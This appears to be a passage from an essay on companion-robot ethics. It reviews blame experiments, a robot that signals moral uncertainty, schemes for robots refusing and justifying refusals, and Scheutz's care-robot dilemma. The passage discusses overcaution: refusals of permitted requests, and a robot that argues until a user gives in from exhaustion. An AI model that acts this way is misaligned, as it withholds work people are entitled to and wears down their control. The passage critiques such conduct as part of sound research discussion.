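| Redirect the train, or let it run | 30 | 50 | 24 / 6 |

Only the childcare and shopping differences were statistically significant. The p-value for lying was 0.042, which is below the usual limit of 0.05 but above the stricter limit of 0.0125 that applies to four comparisons. Wächter and Lindner infer from this that people give about equal weight to the values behind lying and not lying. This inference is too strong, because the lie did receive more blame, and with only about 15 ratings for each option the study could easily have missed a real difference.

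In the lying dilemma, participants were almost evenly divided over what the robot should do, yet the blame they assigned did not depend on whether it had followed their preference. People can apparently disagree with a robot about a hard case without thinking it deserves more blame. In the childcare and shopping dilemmas, people did blame the robot more for going against their wishes, but nearly everyone wanted the same thing, so this comparison only repeats the one in the table.

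### Blame for whole theories

Wächter and Lindner then asked which ethical theory would lead people to blame a robot least. They worked out what a robot following each theory would do in the four dilemmas and added up the median blame for its choices. They also counted how many participants had preferred each choice, with a maximum of 95.

The value-based robot follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Wächter and Lindner assigned a value to each option, such as conformity for obeying the parent and tradition for not lying, and used the blame ratings to rank the values. Conformity ranks first, tradition and benevolence share second place, and universalism ranks last. This ranking leaves ties in the lying and mine dilemmas, which Wächter and Lindner resolved in two ways.

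| Robot | Lying | Childcare | Shopping | Mine | Total blame | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 215 | 45 |
| Rule-following | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Value-based, ties go to the less blamed option | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 93 |
| Value-based, ties go to the preferred option | 35 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 65 | 95 |

The value-based robot was almost bound to do well, because its ranking came from the same ratings that determined its score, and the researchers settled ties by looking at those ratings again or at participants' preferences. Its 40 points of blame are the lowest total any set of choices could receive, and its 95 points of agreement are the highest. Testing the ranking would require applying it to new dilemmas and new people. The researchers acknowledge that with more dilemmas, it might become impossible to put the values in one consistent order.

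The utilitarian robot's poor score depends on how the researchers modelled its choices. Of its 215 points, 150 come from the childcare and shopping dilemmas. In the childcare dilemma, the researchers assume that a utilitarian would allow the film because this produces more happiness in the situation, but they leave out any harm from the film and the parent's reaction on finding out. In the shopping dilemma, they consider a version in which the utilitarian is indifferent because ten euros is worth the same whoever gets it, but then assume that it donates the money because this could make more people happy. A utilitarian robot that returned the money would score 145, and one that also forbade the film would score 65, about the same as the rule-following robot.

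The participants' arguments make that version plausible. Their most common argument in the shopping dilemma, mentioned eight times, was that keeping the money would harm the cashier, which a utilitarian could also argue. Another seven pointed out that the orphanage would still get its three euros.

The rule-following robot also depends on its modellers, who have to choose its rules. Wächter and Lindner chose familiar ones, such as not lying and not causing harm. They suggest that a different code, which puts health before honesty towards Mr. Smith and the majority before the single miner, might minimise blame. But by their own figures, that code would score 65, slightly worse than the familiar one.

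The childcare results are the most convincing part of the study. Nine participants said that the robot should follow its instructions, others cited the parent's authority or the age rating, and nobody mentioned making the child happy. In the mine story, people most often compared the number of deaths. Wächter and Lindner conclude that trolley problems are a poor guide to how companion robots should behave, and this difference supports them. But the four stories differ in so many other ways, such as how many people are affected and whether the robot knows them, that the study can't show why the arguments differed. It also includes no opinions from people of Mr. Smith's age.

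### A robot that sounds unsure

One reason for giving a robot several theories was that it could signal uncertainty when the theories conflicted. Two experiments examined what people think of a robot that does this. In the first, a pilot study reported in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of Immanuel explaining the footbridge case. In every version, the robot said it would push the man off the bridge to save five others.

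For 45 viewers, the robot stated its moral judgment directly, with a few nods. For the other 35, it added words like "I think" and "probably", hummed, spoke more slowly and paused for longer. It also looked at the viewer less and made many unnecessary eye movements and sideways head movements. Stellmach and Lindner took these signals from research on how people express doubt.

They expected the uncertain robot to seem more human and therefore to receive more blame. Earlier research by Bertram Malle and colleagues had found that people blamed a humanlike robot more than a mechanical one for sacrificing one person to save others. The results were:

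| | Certain robot | Uncertain robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blame, all 80 viewers | 4 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Median blame, the 53 viewers new to trolley problems | 3.5 | 5 | 0.029 |
| Viewers who called the decision wrong | 73% | 77% | 0.69 |

Viewers rated blame on a five-point scale. Doubt had no statistically significant effect across all viewers. Stellmach and Lindner then excluded the 27 people who had already heard of trolley problems, because they might have made up their minds without listening carefully. The remaining viewers blamed the uncertain robot more.

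This result is tentative. The researchers turned to the smaller group after the test on the whole group had found no significant increase in blame. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked only for an increase. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.058 for the smaller group. The study also didn't test directly whether doubt affected newcomers more than people who knew the problem.

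Doubt had little effect on whether people thought the decision was wrong. A further test suggested that any difference was smaller than 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin. Ratings of the robot's warmth, competence and morality were almost identical in the two versions, so the pilot gave no sign that doubt made the robot more likeable.

Stellmach and Lindner (2019) added a second experiment in a longer article with the same title. The results suggest that people blamed the uncertain robot more because they saw it as more humanlike, which supports their original explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the robot's doubt and not how humanlike it seemed. Something else that accompanies doubt could have raised the ratings of both blame and humanlikeness.

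Stellmach and Lindner suggest that a robot that hesitates may seem to have thought about the consequences, and people tend to blame deliberate wrongdoing more than impulsive wrongdoing. More than four out of five viewers said they wouldn't push the man, so a simpler explanation is that the uncertain robot seemed to share their misgivings and then chose to kill him anyway.

If that is right, the extra blame is for acting despite doubt, and a robot that stopped to ask for advice might avoid it. The pilot can't settle this because the robot announced the same decision in both videos. Stellmach and Lindner recommend adding a version in which the robot decides not to push, and using a less one-sided dilemma, such as the junkyard lie. It would be just as useful to test a robot that told viewers its principles disagreed and asked what they thought.

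### Refusing an order

Immanuel's participants only answered questions, but people in a home also give orders. A robot that disagrees with an order has to decide whether to refuse and, if so, what to say. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys is unsafe, and that the ability to refuse is meaningless unless the machine can give considered reasons. They also think people should be able to overrule the machine at least sometimes.

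They summarise an earlier proposal by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, in which a robot accepts an order only after a series of tests:

1. Does it know how to carry out the order?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Do its other goals and the timing allow it to do so now?
4. Does its social role oblige it to?
5. Would obeying violate a norm?

Each failed test gives the robot a reason to refuse. If the robot stops at the first failure, the order of the tests determines which reason people hear. In the hot-coffee case, a robot with weak arms would fail the second test and never reach the fifth, so it would leave out the moral reason. To avoid this, the robot could check for norm violations even when it already knows it can't obey.

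Slavkovik and colleagues propose a similar sequence of feasibility, safety, norms and efficiency. Their main addition is a list of which refusals a user may override:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
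| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

If Mr. Smith tells his robot to stop interrupting him about his exercises, it may object that his heart will suffer. Under this scheme, he can overrule the robot because the risk is mainly to him.

The scheme is less clear about other cases, such as a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is about to run a red one. Slavkovik and colleagues say at first that the owner should have no choice here, since obeying would cause serious harm. They later say that users should be able to override refusals that protect their own safety, and give the example of a surgeon who considers a risky procedure necessary. The cases differ because the surgeon understands and accepts the danger, while the blind owner doesn't know about the car. A better rule might allow an override only after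 the robot has described the danger and the person has understood it, which at a crossing would usually mean waiting until the car had passed.

The line between unsafe and unethical orders is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues don't let a user override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers haven't agreed to the risk. But the table lets users override refusals made on ethical grounds, such as an assistant's refusal to send phishing emails because it would be immoral. The people who would receive the emails haven't agreed to the risk either, so the same reason for protecting them applies. The user must understand that the order violates a norm and accept liability, but this mainly helps to assign responsibility after the damage is done.

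A justification has to show why the robot made its decision and why another decision would not have been possible. When the robot refuses on moral grounds, it should state the norm and the reason the norm exists. If the user still objects, the two should discuss it, and the designers need to set conditions for ending the discussion. Immanuel's conversation ended after three steps because the script ended there. A real robot without such conditions might argue with Mr. Smith until he gave in from exhaustion. The requirements for an override could also serve as conditions for ending the discussion, so that the robot would stop arguing once Mr. Smith had shown that he understood its objection and accepted responsibility.

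A robot that examined every order in this way would also be slow. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore sketch three ways of deciding when to consider a refusal. The designer can list certain orders in advance, such as all those that require access to private information. The robot can start checking when some threshold is crossed, for example when its battery is low or a norm may be violated. Or it can examine a random sample of orders and learn which kinds need attention. A fixed list is the easiest to explain to a user, but it misses anything the designer didn't foresee. A learned pattern may catch more, but it could also lead the robot to question one person's orders more often than another's without being able to say why. The paper has no experiments comparing these proposals.

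### When refusing is also wrong

Refusing a request isn't always the safe choice, even though the robot then does nothing. Scheutz gives an example in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. A care robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It has to keep the patient's pain as low as possible and consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in severe pain. The robot offers to help them find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be appropriate and harmless, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

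Scheutz shows why small repairs to the robot's program don't solve such problems. A designer might start by giving the robot a list of forbidden actions. The robot might then do nothing when doing nothing is also wrong, so the designer adds inaction to the list. The robot now chooses the best action not on the list, but in the painkiller case, giving the drug breaks one duty and withholding it breaks another, so there may be no action left to choose. If the designer has the robot fall back on the action with the highest utility, its choice may not depend on which wrong is less serious.

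Adding moral values to the utility function helps only if somebody knows the right numbers and can obtain them in time. Ordinary factors such as energy use also cause trouble. A robot that finds a badly wounded person might carry them to hospital or only call for help, depending on how much energy carrying would use, although energy should hardly matter in such a case.

Scheutz thinks that a human carer's decision would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, how willing they were to break a strict order, and whether they could justify it to the supervisor afterwards. He concludes that robots need explicit representations of duties and norms, and the ability to generate justifications for breaking one. On this view, the robot's choice depends partly on what it could later tell the supervisor. A robot that picks whatever is easiest to justify may therefore favour the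 written rule over the patient, because following procedure is easier to defend to a supervisor than to someone who has spent the morning in pain.

### How a question can weaken a norm

Robots can also influence people's morals unintentionally. Suppose someone tells Briggs's robot to knock down "the tower" when there are two in front of it, and both belong to other people. A robot programmed to clear up ambiguity would ask which tower the speaker means. This helpful-sounding question implies that knocking down one of them would be fine.

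The roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found experimental evidence that such questions give people a false idea of what the robot is willing to do and weaken their sense that the act is wrong in that setting. They trace the problem to the design of dialogue software, which can ask for clarification before the robot's moral reasoning can reject the order.

Immanuel's questions may have a milder version of this effect. When it asked whether its colleague should lie, it presented lying as an open option. In the 2017 conversations it went further by disagreeing with people, which meant defending the lie to anyone who opposed it. Immanuel's designers believe that such discussions help some people become aware of their own moral views. That may well be true of students who volunteer for an experiment, but someone who depends on the robot every day might take its objections as advice.

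A designer can reduce the problem that clarifying questions cause by having the robot check whether each possible meaning of an order is forbidden before it asks anything. The robot should refuse if all of them are forbidden, and if only some are, it should say so when it asks. Suppose Mr. Smith has skipped his exercises and tells the robot to report to his nurse that he did some of them. A robot that asks which exercises to mention has in effect agreed to lie for him. It would do better to say that it can't report exercises he hasn't done, and ask whether he would like to do one now.
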